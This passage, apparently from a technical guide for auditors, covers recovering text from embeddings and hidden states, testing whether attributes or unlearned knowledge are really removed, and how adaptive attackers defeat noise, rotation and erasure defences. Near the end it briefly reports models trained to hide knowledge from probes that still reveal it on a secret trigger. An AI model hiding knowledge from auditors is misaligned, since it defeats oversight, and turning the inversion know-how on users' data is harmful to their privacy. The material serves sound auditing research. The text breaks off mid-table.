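SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ninety were meaningful sentences and 10 were random strings of tokens. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts took about 6,130 seconds and recovered none, but it is an older gradient method designed to find prompts that work well rather than to recover a particular one.

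SipIt also recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts tested on two larger models whose weights were rounded to four bits. It took an average of 112 seconds on Mistral-7B and 549 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large. On both models, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

The search can tolerate small errors in the observed states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at a given position. If the observed state is off by less than Δ/2, it is closer to the true token's state than to any other candidate's, so the auditor can accept the nearest match.

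Słowikowski and Majewski ran SipIt on 100 of their own prompts, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. The most accurate setting of their own method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt is the better choice for an auditor who only wants the text.

SipIt needs the hidden states at every position of a layer. The injectivity theorem implies that the final position's state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that state to future work. Services that return embeddings from GPT-style models usually return one vector per text, whereas SipIt and the method of Słowikowski and Majewski both use one per token. Słowikowski and Majewski's later statement that their method "applies directly" to such services can obscure this difference.

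### Choosing what to test

The auditor should invert the vectors that the company actually keeps, and so needs to know which encoder and layer produced them and how the company combined the states. Mean pooling, a common way to get one vector per text, averages the states at all positions. The injectivity theorem doesn't cover these averages, but they can still reveal a lot. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, trained decoders on mean-pooled vectors from three DNA models. For Nucleotide Transformer v2, the reconstructions were 98% similar to the original sequences at a length of 10 letters and 68% similar at 100.

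The layer can also affect how hard inversion is. SipIt works at any layer and takes only slightly longer at deeper ones. For pooled vectors, Kreuer and colleagues found that the final layers of two of their models were harder to invert than some earlier layers. Failure to invert final-layer vectors is therefore weak evidence that vectors from other layers can't be inverted.

If the company won't say which encoder it uses, an auditor may be able to identify it from search results. Raelijohn and colleagues send queries to a search system and compare the documents it returns with those each candidate encoder would retrieve. Odd queries, including strings of random letters, help to tell encoders apart.

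Results from one kind of text may not hold for another. Seputis and colleagues used vec2text on single embeddings and recovered 36% of easy passwords but only 4% of hard ones. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest, but didn't test, that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose for methods that use a state for every token, because rare tokens are easier to tell apart. An auditor concerned about passwords should test with passwords of the length that users type.

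The amount of computation used in an attack can change the conclusion about whether text is recoverable. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from an encoder called GTR-base. Elaasar and Lopes recovered only 9% of shorter Wikipedia passages from the same encoder, but they used five rounds of correction instead of 50, kept one guess at a time, and trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens rather than Wikipedia passages of 32. Their lower rate therefore reflects a weaker attack. Seputis and colleagues found that when time is limited, more rounds usually help more than more guesses per round.

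Training takes the most compute. For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes trained for about 62 hours on five GPUs. SipIt requires no training, but it has to run a new search for each text.

The decoder should also be trained on embeddings processed the same way as the stored ones. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding embeddings to eight bits reduced vec2text's BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words, from 59.1 to 19.0 on one dataset, while search worked as well as before. But their decoder was trained on unrounded embeddings. One trained on rounded embeddings might recover more text, so the drop doesn't show that rounding protects the text.

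The auditor must also decide what counts as recovery. Exact match is a clear standard but a strict one, since a reconstruction with one wrong comma fails even if it contains the patient's name and diagnosis. Similarity scores can be high even when the crucial detail is wrong. Vec2text turned the name "Rhona Arntson" in a clinical note into "Rhona Arpson", an error that barely affects a score for the whole note but matters a great deal when testing whether the vector identifies her. On these notes, in which researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones, Morris and colleagues recovered 26% of the texts exactly but 89% of the full names. Scoring names, dates and numbers separately is therefore worthwhile.

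Even poor reconstructions can identify someone if there are enough of them. Reconstructions from DNABERT-2, the third model Kreuer and colleagues tested, were only 51% to 56% similar to the originals. The researchers then reconstructed 25-letter stretches from many places in a person's genome and looked for the best match among 1,000 people. When the attacker knew where each stretch came from, and each covered a spot where people commonly differ, 256 stretches reconstructed from DNABERT-2 were enough to identify the right person at least 99% of the time. For the other two models, 32 were enough.

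### Invented reconstructions

A decoder trained on hospital notes may write a convincing note whatever vector it receives, because it has learned what such notes look like. In Zero2Text, for example, an inaccurate matrix W makes c small, so the language model largely determines which words are kept. The result can be grammatical and plausible but contain little from the target.

Swapping vectors between texts shows how many of a decoder's correct words come from predictable phrasing rather than the embedding. Suppose a deleted note read "Patient Ruth Alder admitted Tuesday with chest pain". From its embedding, the decoder writes "Patient Ruth Adler admitted Thursday with chest pain", which gets six of the eight words right. From the embedding of another patient's note, it writes "Patient John Marsh admitted Monday with back pain", which still matches four of the eight words in Ruth Alder's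 note. The true embedding therefore contributed only "Ruth" and "chest", and the other four matches come from the way such notes are written.

An auditor would do this for many notes and compare two averages. Let D(e) be the decoder's output for embedding e, and let s(a, b) be the similarity of texts a and b. The matched score is the average of s(D(e_i), x_i), where e_i is the embedding of note x_i. The swapped score is the average of s(D(e_j), x_i), where e_j is the embedding of a different note. If the two scores are about equal, the decoder is not recovering anything specific to the note from its embedding.

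The swap should exchange whole vectors between texts of the same kind and length. Swapping a hospital note's vector with a recipe's would make the decoder look good merely for recognising a hospital note. Scrambling the numbers within a vector would produce something unlike any real embedding, and the decoder might fail for that reason alone.

Unrelated vectors still allow a cruder check. If the decoder being tested produces a fluent hospital note from the embedding of a cake recipe, fluency is not evidence of recovery. The auditor can also train a second decoder without embeddings to see how well it does from knowledge of the genre alone. Another baseline returns the training text whose embedding is nearest to the target embedding. If this baseline scores as well as the decoder being tested, that decoder may only be repeating its training data.

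Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran none of these controls. Their exact matches are still persuasive, since a decoder is unlikely to guess a whole sentence word for word without using its embedding, though stock phrasing makes this less certain for the health prompts. Their similarity scores are harder to interpret. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context, every kind of prose scored above 87 out of 100. Without a swapped score, we can't tell how much of that similarity any two texts of the same kind would share. Kreuer and colleagues did measure a baseline. Randomly chosen DNA letters were 34% to 44% similar to the true sequences, which makes DNABERT-2's 51% at 100 letters much less impressive.

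A reconstruction's embedding can closely match the target even when the text contains errors, so comparing the two is a weak check of exact recovery. On the 81-token passages, vec2text's first guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.6% were exactly right. After 50 rounds with several guesses, the average was 0.99, but 92% of the texts still contained an error.

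The same check is far more reliable when the auditor has a state for every token. Słowikowski and Majewski ran their recovered tokens back through GPT-2 and added up the differences between the resulting states and the observed ones. By the end of a prompt, the total was about ten orders of magnitude larger for reconstructions with an error than for exact ones, and it jumped at the first wrong token. An auditor can therefore tell whether a reconstruction is correct, and where the first error is, without seeing the original text.

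## Testing whether an attribute has been removed from a representation

A company that stores job applications as vectors may promise that the vectors don't reveal the applicants' gender or the applications' wording. Both promises are about the vectors, so an auditor can test them by trying to decode the gender or the text, without retraining a model for comparison. If 60% of applicants are men, always guessing "man" is right 60% of the time, so a decoder must be more accurate than that to show that the vectors reveal gender.

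A decoder's failure to recover an attribute is hard to interpret. Most removal methods come with evidence that one kind of decoder fails, but a different kind may still succeed.

### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure means editing vectors to remove one attribute while changing little else. An early method, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For an attribute with two values, it works as follows:

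1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Replace every vector x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The edited vectors all have a dot product of zero with w, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection on vectors of words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

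INLP can also remove a lot of unrelated information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to erase parts of speech from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), deleted 17 dimensions in a single step.

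Belrose and colleagues call an attribute linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector, and LEACE is based on this theorem. The theorem covers the logistic loss, which is convex and commonly used to train linear probes.

To see why equal means are enough, suppose every class has mean m. For a convex loss L, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, so for each class z,

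E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + Wm, z).

The constant prediction b + Wm therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, some small change to W lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant prediction.

LEACE makes the means equal with the edit

r(x) = x − A⁺PA(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. The matrix A rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all edits that multiply x by a matrix and add a constant, this one equalises the means with the smallest average squared change. On BERT embeddings of short biographies, it reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

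### Equal means, separable classes

Groups with equal means can still be easy to tell apart. Take four applicants with invented two-dimensional vectors:

| Applicant | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Second coordinate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Woman | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| Man | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Man | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

The women's mean is originally (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated and only the first correlates with gender, so LEACE sets the first to zero. Both means are now (0, 0), and a logistic regression fitted to the edited vectors gives every applicant a 50% probability of being a woman. A decoder that squares the second coordinate still identifies everyone correctly, and a small neural network can learn to do the same.

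Even a straight cutoff, "woman if the second coordinate is above 2", classifies three of the four correctly, which is better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses rather than accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear decoder without damaging the vectors, unless its designer knows in detail how the data was generated. They note that in the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

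### Leakage within groups

LEACE equalises means over the whole dataset, but they can still differ within a subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, but chest tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung.

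He and colleagues prove that, in this situation, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis unless it also removes all linear information about the diagnosis. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without a tube. Suppose that tube status makes no difference to the mean within each diagnosis, so that the mean is m₁ for every group with a collapsed lung and m₀ for every group without one. Then

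mean with tube − mean without tube = (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Since π₁ and π₀ differ, the overall means match only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear probe cannot detect the diagnosis either.

This affects the choice of baseline. He et al. score attacks by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with a chest tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one, so chance is 0.5. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can reach ½ + |π₁ − π₀|/2, which is 0.8 if π₁ and π₀ are 80% and 20%. An attack on the embeddings that scores 0.7 may still reveal information beyond the diagnosis. On real chest X-rays, an attack on LEACE-edited embeddings scored below the diagnosis-only baseline, yet He et al. could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor should therefore also test within each diagnosis group.

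One proposed variant of LEACE equalises the means within each diagnosis. It restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, with about the same leakage within groups.

LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to fit it. A linear probe trained and tested on those same vectors scores 0.5 by construction, so this result doesn't show whether a linear probe could recover the attribute from new patients' vectors.

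### Adversarial removal

An older approach trains an encoder, which turns text into a vector, alongside two classifiers. One uses the vector for the intended task, and the other, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from it. Training improves the adversary's predictions while also adjusting the encoder to make them fail.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training had actually removed a protected attribute from text representations. They trained encoders to predict the sentiment of tweets, with the tweeter's race, inferred from dialect and location, as the protected attribute. They balanced the data so that guessing race would be right 50% of the time. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, which looked like complete removal.

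They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict race from its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but it reached 56.0% accuracy. On tweets that the encoder had never processed, it reached 59.7%. When they trained an encoder to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, instead of its sentiment, a new attacker predicted race with 63.1% accuracy. Without adversarial training, the attackers had reached 64.5% on the sentiment encoder and 71.5% on the mention encoder, so the method had removed only some of the information.

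This probably happened because the encoder only had to stay ahead of one adversary while both kept changing, whereas the new attacker trained against a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once. These changes sometimes reduced the leakage but never eliminated it, and with ten adversaries the encoder could not learn its main task. They concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's own score and should check removal with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

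### Nonlinear erasure

Newer methods try to remove every statistical trace of the attribute, which would prevent any decoder from recovering it. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors similar across groups. They describe the general problem as largely open.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC. To compute HSIC, the similarity of each pair of texts' vectors is multiplied by the similarity of their labels, after subtracting averages, and the products are then averaged. With suitable similarity functions, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. In the paper's main tests on three datasets, the best earlier methods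 left nonlinear attackers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought them close to chance.

Erasing an attribute can greatly reduce accuracy on the intended task. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods on BERT embeddings of biographies when gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, roughly chance. Profession accuracy was then 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when Obliviator could use profession labels during erasure, and about 74% with their own method.

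Simai and colleagues train an encoder to map the original vector x to an edited vector z, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and the gender label. A second loss term, based on HSIC, penalises dependence between z and gender. If the reconstruction were perfect and z were independent of gender, z would contain everything in x except gender. To prove this, they assume that gender is independent of everything else in the text, which is unrealistic for biographies because some professions are mostly male or mostly female.

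Training also uses a finite sample and may not reach either condition. On embeddings from a LLaMA model, gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy at the operating point that Simai and colleagues report. An auditor therefore still has to train new attackers on the edited vectors, whatever the theory behind the method.

### Turning edited vectors back into text

Decoding an edited embedding into text can show what the edit changed. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) trained a vec2text-style decoder on embeddings of biographies, edited the embeddings and decoded the results. They compared LEACE with MiMiC, which moves one gender's embeddings to match the mean and covariance of the other's.

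After MiMiC, the share of men's biographies that human judges thought described women rose from 10% to 86%. LEACE aims to remove gender rather than switch it, but it didn't produce neutral text. After LEACE, the share of women's biographies that judges thought described women fell from 85% to 26%, and the share they thought described men rose from 11% to 66%.

Avitan and colleagues also decoded the unedited embeddings and compared word frequencies, to separate the effects of the edit from the decoder's own errors. After LEACE, the decoded women's biographies used "him" and "mr" more often and "babies", "classrooms" and "compassion" less often. The decoder also tends to change numbers and places, so it may still cause some of the differences.

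One of their examples is direct evidence of leakage. The decoder recovered a male Florida lawyer's full name from the LEACE-edited embedding of his biography and wrote "His practice". The decoder is unlikely to have guessed the name, which makes his gender easy to infer.

The judges' percentages don't measure how much gender information remains. Avitan and colleagues trained the decoder on unedited embeddings, so it never learned to use whatever cues survive LEACE. When the usual cues are missing, it still has to produce a pronoun. A decoder trained on edited embeddings might produce the correct pronoun more often.

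### Noise defences

A natural way to keep a stored hidden state from revealing its prompt is to add random noise before storing it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on five language models. The settings differed in the covariance matrix Σ, which determines how much noise is added in each direction.

Bell measured utility by how often the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same under the noise, and privacy by how often the strongest attacker picked the right prompt from a bank of candidates. No setting preserved at least 50% of the predictions while limiting the attacker to 50% accuracy or less. No setting qualified with the utility requirement lowered to 20% either, and only three did at 10%.

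Bell also proves a limit on Gaussian noise. Let F be a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the hidden state. Small noise with covariance Σ shifts the predictions by about ½·tr(FΣ), measured as KL divergence. If this shift must stay below K, a hidden state with d coordinates has at least one direction in which the noise variance, scaled by sensitivity, is no more than 2K/d. In a wide model, two states that differ in that direction remain easy to distinguish. But real prompts may not differ in that direction, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why all 1,536 settings failed.

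One design concentrated noise in directions where prompts differ a lot but predictions change little. At first it seemed to work very well. On the model Mistral-7B, an attacker who chose the candidate closest to the noisy state was right 7% of the time, against 93% to 95% for other designs with the same effect on predictions.

Bell then gave the attacker the covariance matrix. Instead of ordinary distance, this attacker ranked each candidate state h_c by

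(h̃ − h_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − h_c),

where h̃ is the noisy state. (A small constant added to Σ makes it invertible.) The formula gives little weight to differences in directions with a lot of noise. The attacker's success rose to 100% at every noise level.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose prompt A has the state (0, 0), prompt B has the state (4, 1), and the defence adds noise only to the first coordinate. If the noise moves A's state to (5, 0), it is now 5 away from its original position but only about 1.4 away from B, so matching by ordinary distance wrongly picks B. An attacker who knows where the noise goes can compare only the second coordinate, which still matches A exactly.

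Bell also trained decoders to write out the prompt from the hidden states at every position. These used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and 32-token prompts, with a separate decoder for each defence:

| Noise | Prompts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every direction | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Diagonal | 0% | 1.1% |

The diagonal design adds more noise to coordinates that affect the predictions less. It protected the prompts but greatly reduced utility. Bell's small-noise formula estimates the shift in predictions as σ²d/2 nats, where σ sets the noise level and d is the number of coordinates. With σ = 5 and GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates, this is 9,600 nats, while Bell describes shifts of several nats as destroying predictions. The formula is inaccurate for noise this large, but the noise evidently protected the prompts by overwhelming the hidden state.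 The equal-noise design also used σ = 5, but σ has a different meaning there, so the table doesn't compare the two designs at equal utility.

### Secret transformations

Some search systems apply a secret transformation, such as a rotation, to every embedding. Rotations preserve distances, so search still works, but a decoder trained on ordinary embeddings would probably produce nonsense from rotated ones.

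Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested published systems of this kind against an attacker with matched pairs of original and transformed embeddings. A few hundred pairs were enough to recover other original embeddings. If the transformation is a pure rotation R, each pair of an original embedding e and its transformed version v gives the equation Re = v, and d linearly independent pairs determine R, where d is the embedding dimension. The attacker can then undo the rotation and use an ordinary text decoder.

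An audit of such a system should therefore specify what the attacker knows. If a decoder without any pairs fails, the vectors may be safe from an outsider who steals the database but still vulnerable to a user who can submit documents and obtain their transformed embeddings.

### Training the decoder against the defence

An auditor should therefore test these promises with an adaptive decoder, one trained or designed with knowledge of the defence. For a finished defence, this means:

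1. Apply the defence to labelled examples that the company did not use to fit it.
2. Train new decoders on the protected vectors, including nonlinear ones. Give them anything a realistic attacker could know, such as the noise covariance or some matched pairs.
3. Train the same kinds of decoder on the unprotected vectors.
4. Test all of them on further unseen examples, both overall and within groups, against the best guess without the vector.

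Training a decoder on unprotected vectors shows whether it could have succeeded at all. Bell trained one decoder on 500,000 GPT-2 hidden states, each from the last position of a prompt. It recovered no prompts exactly, even without noise, so its failure on noisy states would have been weak evidence that any defence worked. The decoder that recovered 94% had access to the states at every position.

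Retraining is quick when the attribute is gender or race, because a small classifier is enough. Text decoders can take days to train, so it is tempting to reuse a released one, as Seputis and colleagues did in their test of rounded embeddings.

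## Training a decoder to read forgotten answers from hidden states

To recover an answer that the prompt doesn't contain, such as Ines Falk's birthplace, an auditor needs a decoder that turns hidden activations into words. One option is to train a new output layer for the unlearned model.

### A new output layer at every depth

A language model's output layer works only on the last layer's activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each earlier layer ℓ, as follows:

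1. Give the unlearned model a question q and take the activation at layer ℓ.
2. Multiply it by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. W starts as a copy of the model's own output layer.
3. Adjust W, but not the model, so that the next token of the true answer scores higher.
4. Add that token to the input and repeat until the answer is complete.

Training minimises the average over questions of

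−Σ_t log P_W(a_t | R^(ℓ)(q, a_<t)),

where a_t is the answer's t-th token and R^(ℓ)(q, a_<t) is the activation after the question and the earlier answer tokens. In testing, the decoder has to generate the answer itself.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the other 20%. Training ran for at most 50 passes through the data and stopped early if three passes brought no improvement. They used three benchmarks:

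| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Decoder's task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Answer 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors | Whether the answer entails the true one, according to a separate model |
| MUSE-News | LLaMA2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Continue 100 articles; answer 100 questions with keywords | Word overlap with the truth |
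| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B-beta | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Answer the questions without seeing the options | A language model's rating from 1 to 4 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SAM is a version of NPO designed to withstand relearning, and SURE is designed to withstand rounding of the weights.

### What the decoders recovered

On TOFU, decoders recovered more from the hidden layers of almost every unlearned model than the model revealed in its output. On MUSE-News, NPO cut the model's score for reproducing forgotten articles verbatim from 56.3 to 0.3, and SURE and SAM each cut it to 0.0. Decoders still recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording at several layers of these models. GradDiff and SimNPO didn't fully suppress the text, leaving output scores of 22.5 and 13.9. On questions about the news, decoders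 beat the models' own answers only in the final layers.

One MUSE-News question asks in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for him and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 produced "2005" from all three.

The example is weak evidence of failed unlearning. John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a model could place the party in that year without having trained on the forgotten article. Running a decoder on the retrained reference model would have tested this.

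Reisizadeh and colleagues see their results as support for their theorem that an output layer can be insensitive to a direction in which the activations still carry the answer. But the theorem covers only the last step of the network. Three layers follow layer 28, and they may have altered or overwritten the answer before it reached the output layer. The experiments show that hidden layers can hold an answer the model doesn't output, but not that an insensitive output layer is the cause.

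The theorem's lower bound on the information in the activation is also less general than it looks. With S as the answer and R as the activation, it is

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

Here μ_S is the average position of each answer along the ignored direction, τ² is the variance of the noise in that direction, and N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian. Entropy power is zero for any quantity that takes only finitely many values. If a birthplace is one of four cities, μ_S takes at most four values, so the theorem guarantees only that the information is at least zero.

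### Learning the answers during the audit

TOFU has 20 questions about each author. A random 80% training split contains 16 of them on average, so a decoder has usually trained on many other facts about the author it is tested on. Suppose one training question asks which Arctic port Ines Falk writes about most, and the answer is "Tromsø, the city of her birth". The decoder can then answer a test question about her birthplace just by recognising that the question is about Falk.

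The decoder has ample capacity to store such associations. The output layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B has about 263 million weights, and the TOFU decoder trained on only 320 questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the data by question and don't mention keeping each author's questions in the same split.

The comparison with the model's output is also uneven, because the new decoder has trained on most of the forget-set answers since the unlearning and the model's output layer has not. A higher score for the decoder could come entirely from that extra training.

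The verbatim test on MUSE-News is less vulnerable to this problem, because training a decoder on 80 articles teaches it little about the exact wording of 20 others unless they cover the same story. These results are probably the paper's best evidence that forgotten material remained. However, any two news articles share some words, and estimating the expected overlap requires a reference model.

The appendices don't include a retrained reference either, and its score would not have been zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's retrained reference reveals much about the forgotten authors when asked directly. One question asks what inspiration Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The true answer mentions its rich culture, history and bustling life. The reference, which had never trained on Mammadov's biography,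 answered with "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere", stock phrases it could apply to Baku because the question names the city.

### Linear probes and generative decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders recovered more hazardous content from the RMU model than from the SimNPO and NPO models, even though RMU looked best on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Accuracy on those questions was 31.2% after RMU, 41.6% after SimNPO and 42.5% after NPO. RMU had also passed Li and colleagues' linear probe tests.

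They describe their decoder as strictly stronger than a linear probe, but it is also a linear map from an activation to a set of scores. The two differ in their task. Li and colleagues' probe chooses one of four letters from a single activation, while the generative decoder chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and feeds each chosen token back through the model's lower layers, which can help it find the next one. A model may be unable to rank four options and still hold enough information for a decoder to write the answer. It may also rank the options correctly without holding enough information for the decoder to write the answer.

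The letter probe has the advantage that its training data can hardly contaminate it. The order of the options is arbitrary, so learning that the answer to one question is C does not help with the next. The probe can beat chance only if the model's hidden states encode which option is right. A generative decoder trained on about a thousand biology answers, by contrast, may learn some biology from them.

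A probe's results also depend on where the auditor attaches it. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses the same four-way test but trains the probe on the model's output scores, so the probe cannot detect information that the output layer has discarded.

A third kind of test gives a more favourable picture of RMU. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, shows the model a question with its options and takes the activation at the end of each option. On questions the model knows, Dingeto computes

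w = average of (activation for the correct option − mean activation for the wrong options).

For a new question, the option whose activation has the largest dot product with w is the one the model appears to represent as correct. Dingeto never fits w on a question used for testing.

On gemma-2-9b, RMU reduced this readout's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.39. The readout scored 0.35 on questions the model had not known before unlearning, so little recognition was left. On Zephyr-7B, which Reisizadeh and colleagues used for biology, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.46. The readout does work on models that merely withhold answers, scoring 0.93 on a model trained to answer correctly only when given a password.

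RMU may have destroyed the model's ability to recognise the right option while leaving facts that a generative decoder can still reconstruct. Alternatively, the decoder may have learned some of the facts during the audit, or received partial credit from the judge for plausible biology. The published results don't show which explanation is right. A retrained reference model would help, but none is readily available for WMDP because, as *ICCU* (2026) points out, its hazardous knowledge overlaps heavily with what models learn in pretraining. Dingeto's comparison with questions the model never knew is a reasonable substitute, although the answers to those questions may be harder to guess.

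### Training a model against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), that trains the model to defeat such decoders. It minimises

L_f + αL_r − (β/n)·L_p,

where L_f is the NPO forgetting loss, L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and L_p is the total loss of the best decoders for n chosen layers. Because L_p has a minus sign, the model improves its objective by making the decoders worse. The settings α and β balance the three aims. An earlier method, PRISM, from *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), also uses a probe to guide unlearning, but PRISM's probe only separates harmful activations from safe ones.

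PARS used four layers on each benchmark. It added about two hours of training and increased GPU memory use by 15% on MUSE-News and 50% on TOFU.

The paper's introduction gives much larger improvements than its results tables support:

| Measure | Compared with | Scores in the results tables | Reduction in the introduction | Reduction from the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten TOFU answers appearing within 64 sampled replies | Original model | 84.3 → 73.7 | 82.7% | 12.6% |
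| Verbatim news text after relearning | SAM | 41.3 → 26.8 | 61% | 35.1% |
| Answers about the news after relearning | SAM | 50.1 → 45.3 | 19% | 9.6% |

The introduction doesn't identify the baseline for the 82.7% reduction, but even against RMU, the worst method on that measure, the reduction is only 24%. The introduction also describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but the entailment score in the table is 13.0 after PARS, compared with 26.7 for the original model and 15.6 for SimNPO.

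PARS brings modest gains on most measures but appears to overshoot on one, membership inference. Its score on TOFU is −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and −3.1 to −6.3 for the other methods. The score measures how improbable the least likely 40% of a text's tokens are under the model, in standard deviations from the average token. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen these biographies would be unlikely to give their tokens such low probabilities.

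In the stag-party example, a decoder on the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" at layer 28. PARS had trained against that layer and three others, so testing there favours PARS. The reply is also not a year, which suggests damage to the layer rather than the ignorance of a model that never trained on the article.

A decoder's failure is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed if the model was trained against decoders. Dingeto trained a model to hide its knowledge from the readout described above. The readout's score fell to its level for unknown questions, but the model still answered with 0.71 accuracy when given a secret trigger. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that training against a probe reversed its reading instead of removing it, and the probe's accuracy fell below chance at all four model sizes tested. If the label has only two values, an attacker can then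 beat chance by flipping the probe's predictions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained new decoders on the finished PARS model, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend for adversarial removal. But those decoders had the same design as the ones PARS had trained against, and a different design might recover more. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which introduces a diagnostic for residual knowledge called J-Access, warns in its title against using an audit as a training target.

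### Probing for membership in the forget set

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use linear probes to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, rather than to recover forgotten answers. On TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still identify forget-set texts after every unlearning method they tried.

They support this with a form of Fano's inequality that has no force for a two-way label. It bounds the probe's error rate from below by

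(H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − log 2) / log 2,

where Z is the activation. H(Y) can't exceed log 2 for two classes, so the bound is never above zero. The version of Fano's inequality used earlier for birthplaces does work. For two equally likely classes, a probe with error rate e shows that the activation holds at least 1 − H₂(e) bits about the label.

Goel and colleagues then compare the original model's activation B with the unlearned model's activation U. Partial information decomposition divides what B reveals about Y into a part that only B provides and a part that U provides too:

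I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

If B holds 0.9 bits about the label and U shares 0.3 of them, the unlearning has removed 0.6 bits.

To estimate the shared part, they train one logistic regression on the original model's final-layer activations and another on the unlearned model's. Training penalises both wrong predictions and disagreement between the two classifiers, so they can use only information present in both models' activations. Residual knowledge is H(Y) minus the classifiers' average remaining loss.

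These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, with the sum of the two parts added:

| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
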